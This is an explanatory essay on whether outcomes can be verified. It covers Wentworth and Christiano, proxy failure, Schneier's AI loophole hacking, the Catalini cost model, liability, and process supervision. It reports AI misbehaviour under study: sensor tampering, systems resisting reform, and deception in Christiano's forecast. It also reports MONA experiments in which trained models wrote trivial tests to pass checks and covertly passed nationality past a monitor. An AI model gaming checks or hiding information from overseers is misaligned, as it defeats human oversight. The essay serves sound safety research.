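In the 2024 post, Wentworth predicts that careful research into almost any household object, even a desk, chair or sink, would usually uncover hidden flaws that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

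Anyone can tell within seconds whether a chair is comfortable, but not whether it will give them a sore neck like Wentworth's. People adjust their posture to badly arranged furniture without noticing, and the pain starts only later.

Several commenters answered that a chair's main property is that people can sit on it, which is easy to check. Some properties that protect the body, such as a backrest and no sharp edges, are also easy to check. Wentworth agreed that people can easily have others make things with easily checked properties, but replied that those properties don't usually include everything that matters.

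The commenters have the stronger argument about chairs, because a chair that causes a sore neck is still useful and its owner can replace it. Wentworth's reply is stronger where one unchecked property could do great harm, as in Wentworth's own example of an AI system that strategically deceives its users. It is also stronger for social results that take years to appear, because the property that matters most may be hard to check. For example, a city can test at the end of a training course whether the trainees learned to weld, but it paid for the course to raise their earnings ten years later.

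Wentworth and Christiano also argued over a real product, a portable air conditioner that Wentworth described in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. Buyers rated it 4.7 stars on average, and only 4 of its 104 reviews had one star. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window. Wentworth explained in *Preregistration* that this draws warm outdoor air into the house elsewhere, and that people who enjoy the cool air in front of the machine don't think to blame it for the warm air. A second hose that brings outdoor air directly to the machine largely avoids the problem.

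Wentworth built a second air conditioner hose out of cardboard, hung thermometers around a room and published predictions before the test. Wentworth expected the second hose to increase the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50% and probably by about 100%, while Christiano expected 33% to 43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reported an increase of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

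Both predictions were wrong, apparently because the measure was poor. With the machine switched off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, perhaps because of cooler rooms next door. Wentworth then compared the room with its own temperature when the machine was off. On high fan, the machine had cooled it by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about the factor of two Wentworth had expected. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because it was chosen after the results were in.

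One commenter objected that the single-hose machine had worked, cooling the room to around 66°F on a day of about 86°F, and that buyers may reasonably prefer a cheaper machine that is easier to set up. Wentworth answered that a hose costs at most $20, compared with $300 to $500 for the machine, and that buyers who understood the difference would pay for the hose.

Wentworth chose the product because it seemed to have a flaw, so the test doesn't settle how common such flaws are. But it shows how easily a check can go wrong. Two people who understood the physics agreed in advance on what to measure, and their measurement mostly reflected something else. They found the mistake quickly because they could switch the machine off and see what the room did without it, which a city can't do with a training course. Still, testing the air conditioner took far less work than designing one, as we would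 expect from Christiano's comparison.

### What people choose to delegate

Christiano's everyday examples, such as reviewing papers and choosing software, come from work that people already delegate. Wentworth replies that people tend to delegate the work they can check, because that work is the easiest to describe, buy and sell. If so, people who judge from their experience of delegation would overestimate how often checking is easy.

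Looking only at delegated work could greatly overstate the share of tasks that are easy to check. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 useful tasks are easy to check, and that people delegate 90% of those but only 10% of the other 700. They would delegate 270 easy-to-check tasks and 70 hard-to-check ones, so 79% of delegated tasks would be easy to check, compared with 30% of all useful tasks.

People also change tasks to make them easier to check. A commenter pointed out that most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece is harmless. These sites offer a simpler format that can do less damage. A visitor who sees only the finished site might conclude that checking posts is easy.

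Christiano can reply that the selection does no harm if people choose work for AI systems in the same way. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, for example, proposes starting with AI safety work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. A software company can also turn down a project it cannot test.

Governments have less choice about which problems to take on, since a city can't refuse to deal with unemployment. It could favor policies with quick, visible results, but it would then neglect problems that take longer to solve.

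### What remains to be tested

To test the argument from confirmed flaws, Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognize. Few such cases have been found, but this did not reassure Wentworth, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common.

Wentworth cited juries as indirect evidence, since jurors hear each lawyer point out the problems in the other side's case and still often reach the wrong verdict. Another commenter replied that jurors may have misunderstood or ignored the court's instructions, so their mistakes are weak evidence of whether they can follow an argument.

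A break-in can settle a dispute about a security flaw, but nothing can settle a dispute about a new policy that quickly.

How much a measurer can learn in time about late results depends on facts about the world, including whether early measurements predict those results and how often unmeasured effects turn out to be serious. Computer science does not settle the question for either side. The halting problem does not show that policies are impossible to check, since a city can restrict itself to simple ones, much as Linux restricts the programs it will run. The theory of NP also does not guarantee that policies have certificates.

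## The case that optimizers find passing actions faster than checks are added

A check that works today may stop working once enough people and machines are looking for ways to pass it. Regulators, auditors, developers and others who set checks can respond by adding new ones, but some researchers expect capable AI to find ways around checks faster than people can add them.

Paul Christiano is among those who make this case, although he also defends the view that checking is usually easier than producing. The two positions are compatible because a buyer may find it easier to judge a chair than to build one, while a society could still add checks too slowly to keep up with millions of systems searching for actions that score well.

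### How correction could fail

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and use it to search for whatever would win his vote. Neither method would help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows which advice on that question was good, so an adviser has to understand the question to help him.

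Reducing reported crime is already easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets people try far more strategies and search through far more actions. People would guide the search with proxies, which would gradually stop tracking the goal. For example, a police force might at first lower complaints and make residents feel safer by preventing crime, and later do so by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

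For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. A city that caught its police discouraging complaints could survey residents directly.

Christiano argues that the system would eventually become too complex for people to correct by reasoning about it. They would have to correct it by trial and error too, keeping whichever changes scored well on some measurable target, perhaps over a longer period. The correction would then also depend on a proxy. Suppose the city used an AI system to redesign its police targets and judged the new targets by how much residents trusted the police five years later. The AI system could raise trust by improving either policing or publicity.

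In the last stage, the systems would oppose large attempts to reform them. A system that maximizes a company's profit would have a reason to resist any rule that lowered profit, and there might be millions of such systems.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and the influence of AI systems might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Good economic statistics would be weak evidence that all was well, because the appearance of prosperity would be one of the systems' goals.

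Most of this forecast depends on the middle stage. If people can always judge the corrections for themselves, the last stage need not follow. One commenter thought the forecast already described the present, in which institutions struggle to achieve anything that a short feedback loop can't measure. That supports the mechanism but raises the question of what AI would add.

The researcher Tobias Baumann objected that organizations have always favored goals that are easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, or of choosing whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI does not have to be like this, and was describing only what seemed most likely to go wrong.

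### Changing the readings instead of the world

An optimizer can also pass a check by interfering with the measurement. In an earlier piece, which the researcher Carl Shulman quoted in the discussion of the 2019 essay, Christiano considered an AI system whose goal is to make its sensors show good things happening. The system could improve the world or control what reaches the sensors. Christiano expected controlling the sensors' input to be much easier, because far fewer constraints apply to that input than to the world itself.

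In the training scheme, someone can raise the recorded earnings of 1,000 trainees by changing 1,000 database entries, which is easier than finding employers who will pay them more. Christiano thought that inspecting everything the AI system does would be a hopeless way to prevent this once the system's plans became complicated. The system might, for instance, work with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensor.

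Shulman asked whether the 2019 forecast involved this kind of tampering. Christiano answered that even if people failed to solve alignment, they would probably prevent the most obvious failures for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI system could recognize and penalize. Cameras would still show acceptable scenes when things went wrong, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

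Tampering may be the easiest way to pass an unguarded check, but people can guard their records. A training provider that can't edit the tax authority's files can still pass the check by recruiting people who would have earned more anyway. The city would then have accurate earnings records but the wrong idea of what the course achieved.

### Loopholes in laws

The security researcher Bruce Schneier has a similar worry about laws. His essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, defines a hack as a clever use of a system that follows its rules but defeats their purpose. People can hack a tax code much as they hack software, because a tax code is also a set of rules that turns an input (a year's finances) into an output (the tax owed).

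For example, American technology companies used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. The loophole came from the way several countries' laws combined, so nobody could have found it by reading only one country's laws.

Software companies patch their products all the time, but a mistake in a tax law can take years to fix, and it may not even be clear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should fix it. A mistake in the US tax law of 2017 gave some families of dead soldiers surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone acknowledged the mistake, but Congress took two years to repeal the provision, in December 2019. Schneier incorrectly describes it as still unfixed in 2021.

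Governments can sometimes act faster. Starting in 2018, the same law limited how much property tax people could deduct from their taxable income, so some tried to pay their 2018 tax in 2017. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly would not work.

Schneier asks what would happen if someone gave an AI system the world's tax codes and told it to minimize a company's tax bill. In his *Wired* article *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he writes that the IRS could not deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands.

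Loopholes are easy to check but slow to correct. A company can calculate at once how much tax a scheme would save, and an official who sees the scheme can confirm that it works. This fits Christiano's claim that people can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. But the loophole stays open until somebody changes the law.

Schneier expected ambiguity to give society some protection at first. An AI system needs rules it can process, a goal, and feedback on its progress, and financial markets provide these much better than politics or sport. That protection has weakened since 2021 because language models can now work with ambiguous legal prose.

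Defenders such as legislators, journalists and watchdogs could use the same AI tools to search a bill for loopholes before it becomes law. Schneier therefore expects defenders to win in the long run, after a dangerous period in which the old laws remain exposed. They may do less well if lawmakers don't want to close the loopholes, and Schneier notes that lobbyists put some of them there deliberately. Searching a bill in advance also works better when the harm can be calculated than when it depends on results that come late.

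### A model of two costs

Laws are only one part of the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the problem for work in general, by comparing what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to check the result:

- Cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)
- Cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

Difficulty here means roughly how many things someone must measure to do the task. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a firm's private data. Feedback latency is again the wait for the outcome.

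A firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below the human wage. It can afford to check the task if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, which is the most it would pay for the check. These two conditions divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

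Catalini and colleagues largely agree with Jan Leike and other optimists about the Safe Industrial Zone, where people can verify an answer, such as the shape of a protein, without knowing how the AI found it. They see the danger in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI does the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check its quality. They compare this to thalidomide, a drug chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

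The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. It can hide the problem it is supposed to measure. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 are cheap to automate and affordable to verify (the Safe Industrial Zone), 25 are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify (the Runaway Risk Zone), 25 are affordable to verify but expensive to automate (the Human Artisan Zone), and 20 are expensive to do either way (the Pure Tacit Zone). AI can cheaply do 55 tasks and people can affordably verify 55, so the gap is zero despite the 25 tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and call those tasks the real source of danger.

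### A compiler error and a ten-year investment

The economists contrast a compiler error, which appears within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which takes years to succeed or fail. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run, and reports an error if the translation fails.

In an invented example, a checker earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 1. If the compiler reports an error after 36 milliseconds, or 0.00001 hours, the cost to verify is $100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1 = $0.001. Verifying the investment takes ten years, or 87,600 hours, so it costs $100 × 87,600 ÷ 1 = $8.76 million.

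A checker with an experience score of 10 and the same wage would reduce the cost of verifying the investment to $876,000. If the investor's verification budget were $50,000, the checker would need a score above 175. But experts charge more. If someone with four times the experience earned eight times the wage, the cost to verify would double.

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task, but the investor still has to wait ten years. In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply grows in proportion to computing power, up to 100%.

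Automation may also make checking more expensive, because people gain experience by doing the work that AI takes over. In the simplified model, experience levels off when people learn as fast as they forget. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on such work and 10% on simulated practice, and lose 10% of their experience each year. Their experience levels off at (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 5. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the work and people don't practice more to make up for it, their experience falls to (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage.

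The remaining experts speed up the process because their corrections to an AI system's work give developers data they can use to automate more of what the experts do. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. They conclude that the measurability gap will keep widening unless society invests heavily in checking, for instance through simulated training for people and tools that reveal errors sooner.

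### What the model assumes

The model is a mathematical argument and includes no estimates of its quantities for real tasks. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The gap widens because of the assumption that computing power can keep growing, while human experience is limited by people's time.

One piece of evidence cited for the loss of junior work is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. This suggests that fewer young people are getting experience in these occupations, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

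The formula also counts waiting as work. An investor might spend 50 hours reviewing a company over ten years and could watch twenty other companies in that time. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $5,000, but the formula puts it at $8.76 million. Catalini and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the checker is responsible for the outcome for as long as an error could go undetected.

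Delay does harm because people can't correct a mistake they don't know about. The harm depends on what is at stake, but the formula calculates it from the checker's wage. With the same checker, it gives a ten-year trial of one small training course the same cost as a ten-year national pension reform. The formula is more believable as a claim that long delays make checking harder than as a way to calculate how much harder.

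The formula also assumes that an expert can foresee how a task will turn out without waiting for the result, which is why it divides by experience. This is plausible for a mechanic who has repaired thousands of engines and quickly found out whether each repair worked. It is less plausible for someone who judges ten-year policies, because a forty-year career has room for only four in a row. That person could follow many policies at once, but a single recession might affect them all. The formula uses the same experience score for every task, so it may exaggerate how much experts can help with the slowest ones.

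Unchecked work can also be good. In the model, the harm equals the amount of AI work, multiplied by the share that nobody can affordably verify, multiplied by how far the AI has departed from what people want. If firms use 1,000 units of AI labor, nobody can affordably verify 40% of it, and the AI has departed from what people want by 10%, the harm is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 units. If the AI did exactly what people wanted, the harm would be zero however wide the gap. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI departs further from what people want as the gap grows, and that using other AI systems to check the work could make this worse if they missed the same errors.

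### Whether people would notice and correct the problem

People have often corrected new technologies that gave bad answers. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve linear programming problems. He later used it to plan a diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

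Critics of Christiano's forecast say that people normally try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there. They add that computers have been optimizing measurable quantities for decades, and people still value love and justice.

Defenders of the forecast reply that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which Dantzig could refuse. An AI system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone examines its plan, and its mistakes may be less obvious. They also point out that the forecast is about a future in which AI runs most of the economy, which has no close precedent.

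The diet was also unusually easy to judge, because anyone can see without trying it that 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd. By contrast, a training course that leaves its students no better off might look sensible for ten years. Dantzig's experience is therefore good evidence that people correct absurd answers, but only weak evidence that they also correct plausible ones.

A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that people would detect even subtle abuses. Suppose an AI system with the goal of reducing reported crime makes the report forms longer, so that fewer people complete them. People would quickly notice and forbid it. A system that learns by trial and error would have to fail this way many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and each failure would make people more suspicious. This reply is strong when people can see the trick within days or weeks, but weaker for harms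 that take years to appear and for systems that can predict what their supervisors will notice.

AI could also make the supervisors better. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought Christiano's forecast assumed that human reasoning would stay about as strong as it was, and he somewhat expected people to solve the problem by using AI to strengthen their reasoning. Shulman argued that a state halfway between keeping control and losing it would not last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds designed to maximize clicks. If they had already lost the ability to reverse such harms, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control.

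Another commenter replied that fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong target when people asked them to solve alignment. The plan would be most plausible if people could check the systems' solutions, but then supervision would have been fairly easy anyway.

Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The forecast describes what he thought was most likely to happen if they did not.

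### How bad proxies could become permanent

Even if people noticed that a proxy was doing harm, they might not be able to replace it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes five mechanisms that could keep bad proxies in place:

- **Competition:** A company or government that gave up its AI systems would fall behind rivals that kept theirs, so each might carry on even if all would be better off stopping.
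- **Lobbying:** People who profit from the systems would resist regulation. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- **Ambiguity:** Most statistics would be improving, because AI systems would be optimizing them. Critics might have only a vague sense that something was wrong.
- **Dependence:** Society might be unable to function without AI, especially if people had closed the schools that once trained human doctors and lawyers.
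- **Opposition:** The AI systems might deceive people or resist being changed, because a change would lower their scores.

The first four could delay a correction for a long time, and Clarke thinks opposition could help make the delay permanent. Clarke regards the historical precedents as far from decisive. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity all slowed action on climate change, but some of the climate damage is permanent because of physics, and people can still replace the policies that caused it.

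Farming is a closer match. Farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after a few generations the farmers could no longer feed themselves without crops. Some researchers think farming made the average life worse for thousands of years, though others dispute this.

Clarke's third case is the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools because any tribe without guns was at the mercy of those that had them. Trade made the tribes richer at first, but once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. The British wanted land and power, so the case gives little support to the idea that bad proxies could become permanent without anyone seeking power.

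Clarke also discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments used to track crime and decide whom to promote. According to Clarke, New York's reported crime rate was down by 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that crime had fallen by only about 40%. People eventually discovered the false reporting, but Clarke worries that they might miss similar tampering by AI systems, which are hard to interpret. Shah disagrees, arguing that researchers can inspect a machine learning system far more closely than a human mind. Another commenter replies that it is still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

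Other critics argue that society could rely on AI for everything and still correct a bad proxy, as long as people could identify the AI's faults and the systems did not resist. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, first maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback as well. On this view, lasting catastrophe requires AI systems that seek power and use it to prevent correction.

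Christiano has since largely agreed, writing that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, Christiano expects a smaller loss, in which society fails to use AI well on problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance.

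## The case for judging conduct and limiting damage instead

Patients rarely find out whether an operation was necessary, and a city council rarely learns what a training course did for people ten years later. Societies approve operations and courses anyway. Some people conclude that nobody has to verify an outcome in advance. They would judge how people or AI systems do the work, make whoever causes harm pay for it, and keep mistakes small enough to correct. Four methods are available:

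| Method | What people check | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising process | Whether each step is sound | A supervisor or licensing body | During the work |
| Liability and insurance | Whether the producer caused harm, and what precautions it took | Courts and insurers | Courts after the harm, insurers before selling cover |
| Staged rollout | What happened to the first people affected | Whoever decides on expansion | Before each expansion |
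| Random deep audits | A few cases in full detail | Auditors | After the work, without warning |

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox. The mechanic may have replaced parts that were fine or charged for work that nobody did.

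*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. The gap is what we would expect if some patients were having operations they didn't need, though doctors may simply be healthier. A training course is also a credence good, because a graduate who earns well ten years later can't tell how much the course contributed.

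Competition does not remove the problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modeled a market in which customers can't judge, before or after buying, what they need, and found that it has no equilibrium without fraud.

Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in an experiment with 936 people, who traded as buyers and sellers under 16 sets of rules. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. This can give sellers a reason to cheat. Suppose a major repair costs a mechanic $600, a minor one costs $200, and the price of a major repair is $800. The mechanic earns $200 by doing the major repair honestly, but $600 by doing the minor repair and charging for the major one.

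Some rules imposed liability, meaning that sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Others let buyers see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for a different one. Theory predicted that either rule would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, but letting buyers see the treatment made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little treatment.

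This is good evidence that responsibility for results can protect buyers who can't judge what they are buying. But the rule in the experiment made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, whereas a court has to work out what happened before it can hold a seller responsible.

### Why paying for measured results can backfire

A city that tries to avoid these problems by paying for measurable results can do worse than if it paid a fixed wage, as *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed.

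Suppose a city employs a trainer to prepare students for a welding exam and to help each student find a suitable employer. The city can measure only the exam preparation. The trainer is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between the two tasks. Both tasks matter, so let the value of the work be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If the city asks for an even split, it gets 20 × 20 = 400 units of value.

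Now the city adds a bonus for exam results. Every hour the trainer moves from finding employers to exam preparation raises the trainer's pay without extra effort. The trainer therefore moves all of them, and perhaps works five extra hours to earn more. Exam results are better than ever, but the city gets 45 × 0 = 0 units.

A smaller bonus would not help, because any bonus makes exam preparation the better use of each hour. The trainer will split the time only if an extra hour on either task pays the same. Since the city can't pay for the unmeasured task, it should pay no bonus for the measured one either, even if the exam is a perfectly accurate test of welding.

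The result is this extreme because time spent on one task is taken from the other, and the unmeasured task is essential. If teaching welding well also made it easier to place students, some bonus could be worthwhile. The city could instead give the tasks to two people and pay a bonus only to the one who prepares students for the exam. Or it could restrict how the trainer spends the time, since Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules as a substitute for incentive pay where performance is hard to measure.

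Among electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own salespeople instead of independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. That fits the theory, although a pattern across firms can't show that the difficulty of measuring sales caused the choice.

A fixed wage only removes a reason to neglect the unmeasured work. The trainer still has to be willing to do it and know how, so employers who pay this way also need some way to judge conduct.

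### Rewarding sound steps

*The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought, makes the case for judging conduct in AI. It distinguishes two ways to train a system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the system according to how well its results turn out, while supervising process means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. To build a business adviser by supervising outcomes, developers would train it on the returns from past decisions. To supervise process instead, they would train it to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a supervisor with the tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

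Ought gives two reasons to judge an AI system by its process rather than its outcomes. Judging process allows AI to help with tasks such as policy and forecasts over several decades, where outcome data arrive too late or never. It also leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

People already trust some results for this reason. Archaeologists can't observe when someone made a stone tool, but they can date the sediment around it from the record of the earth's magnetic field in the sediment's minerals. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

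The engineers knew how the parts behaved, and archaeologists can check their dating methods against one another, but nobody has a comparably reliable account of how a lesson in the training scheme in 2026 leads to higher earnings in 2036. People can also follow a bad process faithfully, as physicians did for centuries when they bled their patients according to accepted rules.

Steps are easiest to supervise in mathematics, because each one is right or wrong regardless of what comes later. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but leaves open how far this result extends beyond mathematics.

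Competition also discourages firms from supervising process. Ought concedes that training on overall results can almost always improve a system's score on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones that people had built from understandable parts. A firm that supervised process might therefore lose customers to one that didn't, long before anybody knew whose advice was better.

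### Training on an overseer's approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an Alignment Forum post, treats MONA as a newer name for process supervision and traces the idea mainly to Paul Christiano.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that maximize its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. It can therefore learn to take a step only because that step makes a later check easier to pass. MONA leaves out later rewards and trains the system to maximize the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be.

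In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems in plain English. It wrote tests for the program, then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as ones that all had the same answer, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but performance on separate high-quality tests was poor. MONA lowered the measured reward but improved performance on the separate tests. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random seeds and gave both versions the same rewards at each step.

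Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program written next scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors trivial tests (1.9) over thorough ones (1.4). MONA counts only the first score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to make the tests trivial, even if nobody notices that trivial tests would raise the total.

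In a second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which passed the nationality on to the second step without alerting the monitor. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

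The method protects against schemes that need several steps, but not against a single bad step that the overseer likes, such as flattering a user. It may also rule out good ideas that no overseer would have approved, like AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

The overseer must also base its approval on foresight. When the researchers based approval on what happened after another model finished the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. In the training scheme, the overseer would therefore have to judge each step of the plan without waiting for the earnings figures. MONA stops a planner from gaming those figures, but if the council wrongly believes a course will work, it will still approve it.

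Replacing a perfect overseer with a realistic one may also make the agent less likely to do its task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In data released with the original study, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. In the best version, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original study used about a million, so longer training might close much of the gap.

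### Making the producer pay

Liability delays the check until harm appears. A producer who expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and may know far more about the risks than any regulator. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this incentive fails when the producer can't pay the full amount. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000.

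Suppose a precaution takes $4,000 worth of effort and reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if the law makes people pay for any harm they cause, someone with $30,000 can lose no more than that. The precaution saves them only 5% × $30,000 = $1,500, so they will skip it. Only people with at least $80,000 have enough at stake to take it.

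A negligence rule works better here because people who took reasonable precautions pay nothing. The precaution then removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so it is worthwhile for anyone with at least $40,000. But the court has to judge conduct, which again requires knowing which precautions work.

Insurance can cover the rest of the loss. But a person with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to encourage care if insurers can observe it and to discourage care if they can't. For example, an insurer can confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device more easily than it can tell how well the plant trains its operators.

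Harm that appears late makes all of this harder, because the producer may have spent its money or closed by the time anyone sues. A city could hold back part of a training provider's fee until the ten-year results arrive. If it held back $400,000 that the provider could have invested at 5% a year, the wait would cost the provider about $250,000. Large firms might accept that, but small ones might stop bidding. Shavell warns in a 2005 article that asset requirements can shut out people with little money.

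Diffuse harm may never reach a court. If a product costs each of 100,000 people $50, the total loss is $5 million, but nobody will spend $2,000 on a lawyer to recover $50. Group lawsuits help when the cause is clear, but often it isn't. In the earlier example of a pollutant that raised cases of a disease from 10 in 1,000 to 11, the chance that it caused any one case is 1 in 11. A court that asks whether the pollutant more likely than not caused the illness should reject all 11 claims, so the polluter pays nothing. Charging the polluter an eleventh of each loss would fix the incentive, but somebody would first have to measure the increase.

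Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the producer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. When harm appears late and is spread across many people, the producer is less likely to be able to pay and victims are less likely to sue. This favors safety rules even where regulators know less about the risk than producers do.

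For AI, Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare, extreme losses. They expect firms to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work, and insurers would be natural partners. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that more business liability policies are excluding AI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, which would be Shavell's problem on a much larger scale. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to strengthen the market for AI insurance.

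### Starting small and keeping the option to stop

In a staged rollout, a city or firm tries something on a few people, checks the results, and then decides whether to expand. It doesn't have to predict every fault, because a fault that appears early harms only the first group. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray similarly draws on work by Catalini and colleagues to advise companies to expand automation only as fast as people can trust it.

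How much damage this prevents depends on how quickly a fault appears. Suppose a city enrolls 100 people in a course and doubles the number every year. If a fault in the course shows within months, the city can stop after 100 people. If it shows only in earnings ten years later, the city will have enrolled 100 + 200 + … + 51,200 = 102,300 people by then. The city could wait for each group's results before expanding, but if it went from 100 people to 1,000 and then to 10,000, it would have to wait 20 years to start the last stage.

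Small first stages also make diffuse harm harder to detect. In a trial of 1,000 people, the pollutant would cause one extra case, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

Staged rollout also works only if people can still stop it, and if stopping undoes enough of the harm to matter. Farquhar and colleagues think people can probably still detect and correct bad AI behavior before it causes a catastrophe, but they warn that future systems might spread too widely to correct, or might actively prevent correction. Staged rollout therefore works best when decisions are small and frequent and results come quickly, which are also the cases where ordinary checking is easiest.

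### Random deep audits

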